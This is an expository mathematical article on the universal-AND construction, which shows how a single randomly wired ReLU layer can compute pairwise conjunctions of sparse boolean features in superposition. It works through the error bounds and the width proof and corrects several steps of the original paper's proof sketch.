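# The universal-AND construction: computing all pairwise conjunctions of sparse features in one ReLU layer

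## The task: all pairwise ANDs of sparse features

The universal-AND construction is a way to build a small neural network that computes the logical AND of every pair among a large number of yes-or-no properties of its input. The network has a single layer with far fewer units than there are pairs, and its connections are set at random rather than trained. The construction comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers in that field had already built small models that store more properties than they have units. The construction goes further and shows that a network can compute more new properties than it has units, provided that only a few of the input properties hold at any one time.

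### Neurons, features and sparsity

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In the universal-AND construction, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a set of d neurons that take the same inputs, each with its own weights and bias. The layer's activations are the neurons' d outputs, a(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the vector of inputs, each row of W holds one neuron's weights, and b holds the biases.

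Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of this layer's activations. This suggests that we can test whether a layer has made a quantity available to the rest of the network by looking for a weighted sum of its activations, plus a constant, that gives the quantity. Such a sum is called a linear read-off, and its weights form the read-off vector.

A boolean feature is a property of the input that is either present (1) or absent (0). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. A language model might track ten thousand such properties, but a single sentence will have only a handful of them. The theory assumes that at most s of the m features are present in any input, and calls such inputs s-sparse. In the basic version of the task, the inputs are also basis-aligned, meaning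 that each feature has its own input coordinate. A later section covers a harder version, in which the features share coordinates from the start.

### Storing and computing

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a narrower layer and then recover it. One experiment used five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it represented more than two, with overlapping directions. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, the error that other active features add when one reads off a particular feature.

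Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features f₁ and f₂ stored in one number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) equals f₁ and ReLU(−h) equals f₂ as long as at most one feature is on. If both are on, h is zero and both features are lost. If the features are independent and each is on one time in a hundred, this happens one time in ten thousand, so saving a dimension may well be worth the error.

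Everything described so far is storage, since the features come out as they went in. Any compression scheme can pack many values into few numbers if the values are rarely all active. Computation in superposition also requires the model to compute new functions of the features. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) frames the question as whether a model can implement more nonlinear functions than it has nonlinearities when its inputs are sparse. Each ReLU neuron contributes one nonlinearity, so the comparison is between the number of new functions and the number of neurons.

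Two groups took early steps in this direction in 2022. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of sparse signed features. A dedicated circuit needs two ReLU neurons per feature, one for each sign, but their network used fewer neurons than features by sharing neurons between features. Scherlis and colleagues studied neurons that square their input, and used a small number of them to approximate polynomials of degree two. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues judged that earlier models of superposition either did almost no computation or left some part of it outside superposition, and they set out to treat the general case. Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob had published the construction in a long forum post earlier that year. Lawrence Chan joined them to turn the first part of the post into the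 paper, which they presented at a 2024 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The universal AND and its direct solution

The test problem is the universal AND, or U-AND. Given m boolean features, the network has to make available one new feature for every pair. This feature is 1 when both features in the pair are on and 0 otherwise. That makes m(m − 1)/2 outputs.

The obvious construction gives each pair of features its own neuron, with weight 1 on those two features, weight 0 on all others and a bias of −1. For features x and y, the neuron outputs ReLU(x + y − 1). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when both features are off, 0 when one is on and 1 when both are on, so the neuron outputs 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. This is exact on every input, sparse or not, and each neuron has one clear meaning.

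Ten thousand features form 49,995,000 pairs, so a layer with one neuron per pair needs 49,995,000 neurons. Nearly all of them would output 0 nearly all the time. If ten features are on, they form 45 pairs, so only 45 neurons output a 1, fewer than one in a million. Hänni and colleagues take advantage of this sparsity by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that every neuron serves many pairs.

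The aim is to keep d, the width of the nonlinear layer, small. A network doesn't have to apply all 49,995,000 read-off vectors to that layer. A later neuron can fold the read-off vectors for the ANDs it needs, whether a few or a few thousand, into its own input weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which restates the problem for trained networks, similarly treats its read-out layer as a stand-in for a linear probe (a read-off that a researcher fits to the activations) or for further layers that use a large share of the ANDs.

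The read-offs must be linear, though. If a read-off could include its own ReLU, it could compute ReLU(x + y − 1) from the raw inputs, and every AND would count as present even without the layer.

### When a layer has computed an AND

With fewer neurons than pairs the answers will carry some error, and so the task needs a definition of success. Hänni and colleagues use ε-linear representation. A feature f is ε-linearly represented in the activations a(x) if there is one read-off vector r, with a constant where needed, such that

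|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε for every allowed input x.

With ε = 0.1, for instance, the read-off is between −0.1 and 0.1 when the feature is absent and between 0.9 and 1.1 when it is present. U-AND requires this for all m(m − 1)/2 pairs on every s-sparse input.

The task requires accuracy for every pair on every input, whereas the toy models of Elhage and colleagues minimise an average squared error. An average is a poor measure of success when nearly all the right answers are zero. In the earlier example of ten active features among ten thousand, a read-off that always returns 0 has a mean squared error below one in a million but never detects an AND. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a layer whose expected fraction of errors is below 10⁻²¹ but which still gets some output wrong on most inputs because it has so many outputs.

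The usual notion of a linearly represented feature is weaker in another way. It requires only linear separability, which means that some linear read-off is higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it, though the gap can be arbitrarily small. This may be enough for a researcher to detect the feature, but it may not be enough for a network to keep computing with it. Hänni and colleagues state a theorem that there are linearly separable features whose AND and OR are not linearly separable after any further ReLU layer, however wide.

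A small example shows why. Let the input be two real numbers u and v between −1 and 1. Let the first feature be present when u > 0 and the second when v ≥ 0. Each is separable, with u and v themselves as the read-offs. Any read-off from a ReLU layer applied to this input is a continuous function g of u and v. If g separates the AND, there is a threshold c such that g ≤ c wherever the AND is absent and g ≥ c wherever it is present. At u = 0, v = ½ the AND is absent, but any small increase in u makes it present, so g = c there by continuity. At u = ½, v = 0 the AND is present, but any small decrease in v makes it absent, so g = c there too. Separability requires g to be strictly higher at the second point than at the first, so g cannot separate the AND. The same argument with other boundary points shows that the OR is not separable either.

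The paper's proof sketch mistakenly uses strict inequalities for both features, u > 0 and v > 0. With these, a layer of three neurons does separate the AND, because the smaller of u and v equals u − ReLU(u − v) and is positive exactly when both are. Changing one inequality to ≥ repairs the proof. In either version, any ReLU layer's approximation of the AND is off by at least ½ on some input, because the AND jumps from 0 to 1 between inputs that are arbitrarily close together.

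Features with a guaranteed margin can be combined in the next layer if the read-off error is small enough, whereas separability alone does not guarantee this. If two read-offs give f₁ and f₂ to within ε, their sum t is within 2ε of f₁ + f₂. A neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(t − 1) then gives f₁ AND f₂ to within 2ε, because ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs. Adding a second neuron gives the OR as ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), also to within 2ε. Hänni and colleagues prove a similar theorem, but the constants in their sketch would leave errors of up to ¾ even with perfect read-offs, which the neurons described here avoid. The error may double with each step, so a deep network needs some way to reduce it.

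### The baseline: an error of one quarter

Before crediting a layer with computing ANDs, one should ask how well a read-off could do with no layer at all. It does surprisingly well. The sum x + y is largest when both features are on, and the estimate (x + y)/2 − ¼ is never more than ¼ away from the AND:

| x | y | x AND y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | (x + y)/2 − ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −¼ |
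| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¾ |

No other linear estimate has a smaller worst-case error. Let L(x, y) be the value of any linear estimate of x AND y when all other features are off. Because L is linear apart from a constant, L(1, 1) = L(1, 0) + L(0, 1) − L(0, 0). If the error never exceeds ε, the left side is at least 1 − ε and the right side is at most 3ε, so ε is at least ¼.

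An error of a quarter is therefore the baseline to beat. It is small enough for a yes-or-no answer about one pair, since answering yes exactly when the estimate exceeds ½ is always right. The error becomes a problem once a later neuron adds several ANDs together, which is the ordinary way to build a larger logical expression.

For z = (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄), adding the two baseline estimates gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − ½. The estimate for (x₁ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₄) is the same, so it loses the information about which variables were paired. For example, the estimate is ½ both when only x₁ and x₂ are on, where z is 1, and when only x₁ and x₃ are on, where z is 0.

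Choosing the weights more carefully does not help. For any linear estimate, the values at the inputs {x₁, x₂ on} and {x₃, x₄ on} have the same total as the values at {x₁, x₃ on} and {x₂, x₄ on}, because each variable is on once in each pair of inputs. The correct totals are 2 and 0, so the estimate must be off by at least ½ on at least one of the four inputs. If at most two features are ever on, a constant guess of ½ has no larger error than that.

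The loss is even clearer for exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on and equals x + y − 2(x AND y). Replacing the AND with the baseline estimate gives ½ for every x and y. An AND accurate to within 0.01 gives the exclusive or to within 0.02.

The required ε depends on how many ANDs a later neuron adds up and on how their errors combine. To recover a sum of k ANDs by rounding to the nearest whole number, the total error must stay below ½. If the k errors all have the same sign, they can add up to kε, so ε must be below 1/(2k). At k = 2 that bound is ¼, and the baseline is already at its limit. Independent errors that average to zero partly cancel, and their sum is typically about ε√k, so an ε somewhat below 1/√k is enough for most inputs. For a hundred ANDs, ε must be below 0.005 if the errors share a sign, but it can be a few hundredths if they are independent and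 average to zero. The stricter bound is safer for the universal-AND layer. Hänni and colleagues note in their proof that the layer's read-offs never fall below the true value of the AND, so their errors cannot cancel.

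## Building the layer and reading out a conjunction

A builder first chooses the number of features m, the number of neurons d and a connection probability p. The construction then takes four steps:

1. For every neuron and every feature, set the weight to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, independently of all the other weights.
2. Set the bias of every neuron to −1.
3. For each pair of features k and l, list the neurons that have weight 1 on both. These are the pair's shared neurons, written Γ(k,l).
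4. Estimate k AND l as the average activation of the neurons in Γ(k,l).

Steps 1 and 2 build the layer, and steps 3 and 4 define the read-offs. The read-off vector for k AND l is 1/|Γ(k,l)| at each shared neuron and 0 elsewhere, where |Γ(k,l)| is the number of shared neurons. Which neurons are shared depends only on the wiring, so the builder can write down every read-off vector before the layer processes any input.

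Since every weight is 0 or 1, a neuron's activation is the number of its connected features that are on, minus one, and never less than zero. It is 0 when at most one is on, 1 when two are on, and 2 when three are on. A positive activation therefore means that at least two connected features are on, but it does not identify them. A neuron with a hundred connections outputs 1 for any of 4,950 pairs, so identifying the pair requires comparing several neurons with different connections.

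### A layer with six features

A small example has four neurons and six features. Neuron A is connected to features 1, 2 and 3, neuron B to 1, 2 and 4, neuron C to 1, 3 and 5, and neuron D to 2, 5 and 6. Features 1 and 2 share neurons A and B, so the estimate of 1 AND 2 is (A + B)/2.

| Features on | A | B | C | D | (A + B)/2 | 1 AND 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
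| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When only features 1 and 2 are on, the estimate is exact. When only 1 and 3 are on, neuron A outputs 1, so the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0. When all three are on, A outputs 2, and the estimate is 1.5 instead of 1. Both errors occur because feature 3 connects to A, one of the two neurons that features 1 and 2 share, and so adds 0.5 to the neurons' average output.

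Feature 4 has the same effect through neuron B. If features 1, 3 and 4 are on, feature 3 takes the place of the missing feature 2 at neuron A, and feature 4 takes its place at neuron B. The estimate is then 1, the same as when features 1 and 2 are on, so this layer cannot reliably detect 1 AND 2 when three features may be on at once.

Some of the other pairs do worse. Features 2 and 3 share only neuron A, so the estimate of 2 AND 3 is A's activation, which is already 1 when features 1 and 2 are on. Five of the fifteen pairs (1 and 6, 3 and 4, 3 and 6, 4 and 5, 4 and 6) share no neuron, so there is nothing to average. Random wiring of the same density would give about the same fraction. The layer has half of all possible connections, and with p = ½ and four neurons, a given pair shares no neuron with probability (1 − ¼)⁴, or about 0.32.

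More shared neurons would make the errors smaller. Suppose features 1 and 2 shared twenty neurons and feature 3 connected to only one of them. The estimate of 1 AND 2 would then be 0.05 when 1 and 3 are on, and 1.05 when all three are on.

This dilution has a limit in a random layer. Feature 3 connects to each shared neuron with probability p, so on average it adds p to the estimate, however many shared neurons there are. More shared neurons do make large deviations from that average rarer. With p = 0.05 and two shared neurons, feature 3 has about a 10% chance of adding 0.5 or more. With twenty, it has about a 0.3% chance of adding more than 0.2.

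### The read-off in general

Take any pair k and l and one of its shared neurons. Let t be the number of other active features that connect to this neuron. The total inside the ReLU is x_k + x_l + t − 1, where x_k and x_l are 1 or 0 according to whether the two features are on. With both on, the total is 1 + t. With one on, it is t. With neither on, it is t − 1, and the ReLU replaces this with 0 if t is 0. Averaging over the shared neurons gives the read-off:

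| Features k and l | True AND | Read-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 + average of t |
| One on | 0 | average of t |
| Neither on | 0 | average of max(0, t − 1) |

Since t is a count, the error is never negative. A read-off below 1 therefore means the AND is absent, and the layer's only mistakes are false alarms. If the error is at most E, subtracting E/2 from the read-off centres the error range on zero. This halves the worst-case error, but the read-off for a true AND can then fall slightly below 1.

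When at least one of the two features is on, each other active feature adds to the estimate the fraction of the pair's shared neurons that it connects to. In the six-feature layer, features 3 and 4 each connect to half of the neurons that 1 and 2 share, so each adds 0.5 to the estimate of 1 AND 2 whenever 1 or 2 is on.

The errors are smaller when neither feature is on. In their proof sketch, Hänni and colleagues write the total inside the ReLU as the AND of the two features plus the interference from all the others. This is right when at least one of the pair is on, but when both are off, the total is one lower than their formula gives. A neuron shared by the pair then activates only if at least two other active features connect to it, so fewer neurons activate by mistake.

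Suppose exactly s features are on. If k and l are both on, each of the other s − 2 active features connects to a given shared neuron with probability p, so the average error is (s − 2)p. If only one of the pair is on, the average error is (s − 1)p. If neither is on, it is about s(s − 1)p²/2 when sp is small. With five features on and p = 0.05, these averages are 0.15, 0.20 and about 0.02. The average error is largest when exactly one of the pair is on, because one more active feature can interfere than when both are on.

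*Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned online summary of the construction, finds the same pattern and concludes that sp must be well below 1. The product sp is roughly the number of active features that connect to a typical neuron.

### Choosing the bias and the connection probability

The bias of −1 makes the layer nonlinear. With a bias of 0, each neuron would output the number of its connected features that are on. That number is never negative, so the ReLU would leave it unchanged and the layer would be a linear function of the input. No read-off from the layer could then beat the baseline error of ¼.

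With a bias of −2, a neuron would output 0 even with two features on, so an active pair on its own would be undetectable. A bias between −1 and −2 would give a small positive output for two features, which the read-off could scale back up to 1, but this would also increase the interference. With a bias of −1.5, two active features give 0.5 and three give 1.5. Doubling makes these 1 and 3, so a third active feature adds 2 to the neuron's contribution, compared with 1 for a bias of −1.

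A bias between 0 and −1 has the opposite fault, because a single active feature produces a positive output. At −0.5, one active feature gives an output of 0.5 and two give 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 makes the read-off correct when both features of a pair are on, but leaves it at ⅓ when only one is on, even without interference. Subtracting a constant can spread the error over the cases but cannot remove it. A bias of −1 gives exactly 0 for one active feature and 1 for two.

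The connection probability p has to be high enough that every pair of features shares at least one neuron. A neuron connects to both features of a pair with probability p², so a pair shares p²d neurons on average and shares none with probability about e^(−p²d). With an average of three shared neurons per pair, about 5% of pairs have none. For ten thousand features, that is roughly 2.5 million pairs whose conjunctions cannot be read out. To cover every pair, the average has to grow with the logarithm of the number of features.

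If p is too large, each neuron receives input from many active features. When p = 1, every neuron connects to every feature, so all d neurons output the same number. The read-offs for all pairs are then identical, so the layer shows how many features are active but not which ones.

Between these extremes, a more accurate layer has to be wider. Halving p roughly halves the interference when at least one feature of the pair is on, but it leaves each pair with a quarter as many shared neurons. Restoring that number takes four times as many neurons in the layer, so the width grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.

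### How random wiring serves every pair

Each neuron helps compute the conjunction of every pair of features connected to it. With ten thousand features and p = 0.05, a typical neuron connects to 500 features and so contributes to about 125,000 pairs. Reusing neurons on this scale works only if the set of neurons connected to both features in a pair is clearly different for different pairs.

Suppose instead that the builder sorted the features into groups and connected every feature in a group to the same neurons. If features 1, 2 and 3 were in one group, the read-offs for 1 AND 2, 1 AND 3 and 2 AND 3 would all average the same neurons, and we could not tell these pairs apart however many neurons we added. Features from different groups would share no neurons.

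Random wiring avoids both problems without any planning for individual pairs. Every pair has the same expected number of shared neurons, and the sets for different pairs overlap little. Of the neurons that features 1 and 2 share, a fraction of about p (5% at p = 0.05) also connect to feature 3, so 1 and 3 share them too. For two pairs with no feature in common, such as 1 and 2 versus 3 and 4, the overlap is a fraction of about p², or 0.25% at the same p.

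The only randomness is in the builder's draw of the weights. After that the layer is fixed, so an input that gives a bad read-off will give the same one every time. For the layer to compute the universal AND, a single draw has to work for all pairs and all allowed inputs at once. Failure on any one pair and input therefore has to be extremely unlikely. A builder who gets a bad draw can discard it and draw again.

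### What a later component reads

No layer needs a unit for each of the m(m − 1)/2 ANDs, because a read-off vector is only a set of weights that a later neuron could use. In the six-feature layer, the read-off vector for 1 AND 2 puts weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0 on neurons A to D. Features 3 and 5 share only neuron C, so the weights for 3 AND 5 are 0, 0, 1 and 0. A later neuron that needs the sum of these two ANDs can use the weights ½, ½, 1 and 0, without a separate unit for either AND.

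A later neuron can also compute the exclusive or, x + y − 2(x AND y), but it needs x and y to do so, and the layer's activations do not provide them. Every neuron outputs 0 when only one feature is on, just as when none is, so the network has to carry the original features past the layer. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can do this through the residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its output.

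The formula subtracts twice the AND, so an estimate of the AND that is too high makes the exclusive or too low by twice the error. With features 1 and 3 on in the six-feature layer, the estimate of 1 AND 2 is 0.5, so the exclusive or of 1 and 2 comes out as 1 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 instead of 1. A threshold of ½ gives the right exclusive or only if the error in the AND is below ¼.

### ANDs of more than two features

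Hänni and colleagues change the bias to −(n − 1) to compute ANDs of n features. With n = 3, the bias is −2, and a neuron outputs 1 when exactly three of its connected features are on and 0 when fewer are. The read-off for a set of n features is the average output of the neurons that connect to all of them. If all n are on, the read-off is 1 plus the average of t, where t again counts the other active features at each neuron. If n − 1 are on, it is the average of t. If fewer are on, the interference is smaller still.

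A neuron connects to all n features in a set with probability pⁿ, so each set has pⁿd shared neurons on average. At p = 0.1, an average of ten shared neurons requires 1,000 neurons for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100,000 for sets of four. Hänni and colleagues raise p instead. With 1,000 neurons, keeping an average of ten per set requires a p of 0.1 for pairs, about 0.22 for triples and about 0.32 for sets of four. But each additional active feature then adds about 0.22 to the read-off for triples and about 0.32 for sets of four.

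Large ANDs therefore need more neurons than their lemma suggests. The lemma gives a sufficient width of about n/ε², up to logarithmic factors. In their wiring, one extra active feature adds about p to the read-off for an AND that is present, so keeping the error below ε requires p to be below about ε. For each set to have any shared neurons, d must then be at least on the order of 1/εⁿ. This agrees with the stated width for pairs but exceeds it for larger sets when ε is small. The interference does vanish as the layer grows, which is all their proof sketch shows, but it vanishes more slowly for larger n.

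A three-way AND can also be read from the original layer, with its bias of −1. *Computation in Superposition* takes the average activation of the neurons connected to each pair of features, adds the three averages, and subtracts the average over the neurons connected to all three features. Without interference, when all three features are on, each pair average is 1 and the triple average is 2, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. When only two are on, one pair average and the triple average are both 1, and the other pair averages are 0, so the result is 0. When one or none is on, every term is 0.

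This method doesn't need a second set of neurons with a different bias, but p still has to be large enough for every triple to have shared neurons. It also adds its own interference. Some of the neurons that features 1 and 2 share also connect to feature 3, so when all three features are on, each pair average is about 1 + p and the result is about 1 + 3p. Because the formula subtracts one of its terms, interference from other features can also push the result below the true value, which never happens with the simple average.

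Any logical function of n features can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of up to n of those features. Hänni and colleagues use this to compute small boolean circuits in one layer. In a circuit of two-input gates that is L gates deep, each output depends on at most 2^L features. They place blocks of neurons side by side, one for each AND size from 2 to 2^L, and read the circuit's outputs from all the blocks together.

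The error then depends on how many ANDs the function needs and on the size of their weights. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of features is on, is a hard case. For three features it is x + y + z − 2(xy + xz + yz) + 4xyz, where each product is an AND. The weights double in size with each feature added to the AND, so for ten features the ten-way AND has a weight of −512. An error of 0.01 in that AND shifts the parity estimate by more than 5, although parity is always 0 or 1.

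## Why the error is small: the proof

The average error is at most (s − 1)p, so a small connection probability p keeps it small. But the universal AND needs accurate read-offs for every pair and every allowed input at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single random draw of the weights can achieve this. For fixed sparsity s and error ε, and for every sufficiently large number of features m, there is a layer with d = O(log⁸m/ε²) neurons whose read-offs give all m(m − 1)/2 ANDs to within ε on every s-sparse input. The O hides a constant factor that does not depend on m, and log is the natural logarithm.

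The paper sketches the argument. Its appendix derives the theorem again from a more general result about chosen sets of ANDs, but assumes that the width is at least some fixed power of m, and log⁸m falls below any such power once m is large enough. The Chernoff bound and the union bound, two standard tools from probability, are enough to complete the sketch.

### The error as a ratio of counts

Let Γ(k,l,j) be the set of neurons that connect to all three features k, l and j. These are the neurons shared by k and l that also pick up interference from j.

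Suppose features 1 and 2 share 100 neurons. Feature 3 connects to 5 of them and feature 4 connects to 7, and two neurons belong to both groups. If features 1, 3 and 4 are on, interference adds 2 at each of those two neurons and 1 at eight others. The total is 12, so the average over the 100 shared neurons is too high by 0.12, which is 5/100 + 7/100. The overlap between features 3 and 4 makes no difference, because the total counts each connection once. In general, when at least one of k and l is on,

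error = (sum of |Γ(k,l,j)| over the other active features j) / |Γ(k,l)|.

Each of these features, of which there are at most s − 1, contributes the ratio |Γ(k,l,j)|/|Γ(k,l)|.

If neither k nor l is on, a shared neuron with t active connections outputs t − 1, or 0 if t is 0. Since t is at most s, t − 1 is at most (1 − 1/s)t. The error is therefore at most (1 − 1/s) times a sum of at most s ratios. In the example, when only 3 and 4 are on, the only neurons that activate are the two connected to both, and the error is 0.02.

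In all three cases, the read-off error is at most (s − 1)R, where R is the largest ratio for any pair and any third feature. The worst input for a given pair has one of the pair's features on, together with the s − 1 features outside the pair that have the largest ratios, and its error is exactly the sum of those ratios.

This means the proof doesn't have to consider each input separately. With ten thousand features, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ inputs with exactly five features on, but only about 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples of features. If the triple counts are small enough compared with the pair counts, the error is small on every input. A builder can also check a particular draw of the weights by counting connections, without running the layer on any input.

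### The expected counts

A neuron connects to one given feature with probability p, to two given features with probability p², and so on. Multiplying by d gives the expected number of neurons that connect to all the features in a set. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d:

| Features in the set | Expected number of shared neurons | With p = log²m/√d | With also d = log⁸m/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
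| 1 | pd | √d log²m | log⁶m/ε |
| 2 | p²d | log⁴m | log⁴m |
| 3 | p³d | log⁶m/√d | ε log²m |
| 4 | p⁴d | log⁸m/d | ε² |

Each extra feature multiplies the count by p. The ratio of the expected triple count to the expected pair count is therefore p.

The formula for p includes √d so that every pair has shared neurons. That requires p²d to be at least about 2 log m, so p cannot fall much below 1/√d. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the forum post that came before the paper, gives this as the reason for the choice. The factor log²m raises p²d to log⁴m, well above the minimum.

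### The Chernoff bound and the union bound

For any given pair of features, each of the d neurons connects to both with probability p², independently of the other neurons, so the number of shared neurons is distributed like the number of heads in d tosses of a biased coin. The larger the mean of such a count, the less likely the count is to differ from it by a large fraction of the mean. By the Chernoff bound, for a count with mean μ, the chance of getting μ/2 or less is at most e^(−μ/8), and the chance of getting 3μ/2 or more is at most e^(−μ/12). The first bound is about 8% for a mean of 20 and about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a mean of 200.

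The union bound extends this from one pair to all pairs. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of a million events has a chance of one in a billion, the chance that any of them happens is at most one in a thousand. The events don't have to be independent, which matters here because the counts for different pairs aren't. The count for features 1 and 2 and the count for features 1 and 3 both depend on which neurons feature 1 connects to.

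There are fewer than m²/2 pairs and fewer than m³/6 triples, so the union bound works if the chance of failure for each pair or triple falls faster than 1/m³. Hänni and colleagues use a stronger condition, that the probability falls faster than every fixed power of 1/m, and call such a probability negligible. The sum of any polynomial number of negligible probabilities is also negligible.

The forum post works out the case where a pair shares log⁴m neurons on average. It bounds the probability that the actual number differs from this average by more than log³m. The Chernoff bound gives 2e^(−(log²m)/3), or 2m^(−(log m)/3). The post drops the 3 partway through, but the probability is still negligible because the exponent (log m)/3 grows with m.

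The version of Bernstein's inequality in the paper's appendix is too weak for this step. For a sum of n independent terms, each of size at most 1, it bounds the sum's deviation from its mean by √n, up to logarithmic factors. The number of neurons a pair of features shares is a sum of d such terms. At the theorem's width, √d is log⁴m/ε, which is more than the mean of log⁴m, so this inequality cannot rule out a pair with no shared neurons. The Chernoff bound can, because it takes into account that each neuron is very unlikely to connect to both features.

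### One draw for every pair and every input

We call a draw of the weights good if every pair of features shares at least half its expected number of neurons and every triple shares at most 1.5 times its expected number.

For a single pair, the chance of falling below half the expected number is at most e^(−(log⁴m)/8). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them does so is at most m²/2 times this bound, which goes to zero as m grows. For a single triple, the expected number is ε log²m at the theorem's width, so the chance of exceeding one and a half times that number is at most e^(−(ε log²m)/12), which equals m^(−(ε log m)/12). For fixed ε, (ε log m)/12 grows with m and eventually exceeds 4. The triples then add at most (m³/6) × m⁻⁴, or 1/(6m), to the chance of a bad draw. Almost every draw is therefore good for large m.

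In a good draw, no ratio exceeds 3p, since (3/2)p³d divided by (1/2)p²d is 3p. Every read-off error is then at most

3(s − 1)p = 3(s − 1) log²m/√d.

With d = log⁸m/ε², this is 3(s − 1)ε/log²m, which is below ε when log²m exceeds 3(s − 1). This proves the theorem.

A good draw of the weights gives accurate read-offs for every input. This is stronger than showing that, for each input, almost every draw gives accurate read-offs, because the few bad draws might differ from input to input and leave no draw that works for all of them. Hänni and colleagues get from the weaker claim to the stronger one with another union bound, over the fewer than m^s inputs with s features on. Counting triples avoids that step. The definition of a good draw does not depend on s, so the same draw works for every sparsity, with an error bound proportional to s − 1. An adversary who sees the weights before choosing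 the input still cannot push the error above this bound.

The sketch has a small gap when neither feature of the pair is on. For this case, Hänni and colleagues bound the error using the number of neurons shared by each set of four features, and they assume this number is close to its expected value. But at the theorem's width the expected value is ε², which is less than one neuron. Most sets of four share no neurons, some share several, and the largest count grows with m even though the mean does not. Their bound here therefore holds on average but not for every input. The bound by triple counts covers this case without using sets of four, so the theorem stands.

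### Where the eighth power comes from

The proof's bound is loose. At d = log⁸m/ε², the error is smaller than ε by a factor of about log²m, which is 85 for ten thousand features. The slack comes from the step where the paper combines its cases.

When at least one feature of the pair is on, Hänni and colleagues derive an error of order s²log²m/√d, which is s²p. When neither is on, they derive s³log⁴m/d, or s³p². They then replace both with the looser bound log⁴m/√d, which is valid when s is fixed and m is large because log²m eventually exceeds s². Setting this bound equal to ε gives the width of log⁸m/ε².

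The case bounds are too large by a factor of s. To bound the total interference, the paper multiplies the largest interference at any neuron, about s, by the number of neurons with any interference, which it bounds by the sum of the triple counts. But that sum already counts a neuron once for every active feature that connects to it, so multiplying by s counts the same interference again. In the example with 100 shared neurons, this method gives 2 × 12/100 = 0.24, but the error is 0.12. Summing the interference exactly reduces the bound from s²log²m/√d to s log²m/√d.

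| Bound on the error, up to a constant | How it arises | Width that brings it down to ε |
|---|---|---|
| log⁴m/√d | the paper's combined bound | log⁸m/ε² |
| s² log²m/√d | the paper's bound with at least one feature on | s⁴ log⁴m/ε² |
| s log²m/√d | the exact sum | s² log⁴m/ε² |

For fixed s and ε, a width of order log⁴m/ε² is enough. The paper does not draw this conclusion, but the same proof gives it. If the pair count stays at log⁴m and p = ε/(3s), the width is log⁴m/p² = 9s²log⁴m/ε². In a good draw the error is at most 3(s − 1)p = (s − 1)ε/s, which is below ε. The expected triple count is ε log⁴m/(3s), and the chance that a given triple's count exceeds 1.5 times this is at most e^(−(ε log⁴m)/(36s)). For fixed s and ε this chance is again negligible, so almost every draw is good.

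The larger width has the advantage of not depending on s. By the bound 3(s − 1)ε/log²m, a layer of width log⁸m/ε² works for every s up to about (log²m)/3, so the builder need not know s in advance. Hänni and colleagues also say that their results extend to s growing like a power of log m, with suitable changes to the logarithmic factors.

### A larger connection probability

Even log⁴m shared neurons per pair is more than necessary. Each pair needs only enough shared neurons for the fraction connected to any third feature to be reliably close to p, and a constant multiple of (s/ε) log m suffices. The following calculation, also not in the paper, uses this to get a width of order s³ log m/ε³.

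Set p = ε/(2s), so that the average error is below ε/2. If every ratio is below twice the mean ratio, 2p = ε/s, then every error is at most (s − 1)ε/s, which is below ε. Let the layer have d = 24 log m/p³ = 192 s³ log m/ε³ neurons, rounded up.

A pair then shares p²d = (24 log m)/p neurons on average. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that a given pair shares at most half that many is at most e^(−(3 log m)/p) = m^(−6s/ε). Since s is at least 2 and ε is at most 1, this is at most m⁻¹², which is tiny even after multiplying by the number of pairs.

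Now take a pair that shares n neurons, with n at least (12 log m)/p. A third feature connects to each of them with probability p, so it connects to pn of them on average, and pn is at least 12 log m. By another form of the Chernoff bound, a count with mean μ reaches 2μ with probability at most e^(−μ/3), which here is at most e^(−4 log m) = m⁻⁴. There are fewer than m³/2 ways to choose a pair and a third feature, so the probability that any ratio reaches 2p is at most 1/(2m). Adding the probability of failure for the pairs, the total probability of a bad draw is below 1/m.

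With p = ε/(2s) the expected triple count is 24 log m, which does not depend on s or ε.

The widths differ in what they hold fixed:

- In log⁸m/ε², both s and ε are fixed while m grows, and for large m the extra powers of log m absorb the dependence on s.
- In s²log⁴m/ε², the dependence on s is visible, but log³m still has to be well above s/ε before the triple counts can be trusted.
- In s³log m/ε³, nothing is fixed. With the constant 192, the width is sufficient for every m, every s from 2 upwards and every ε up to 1.

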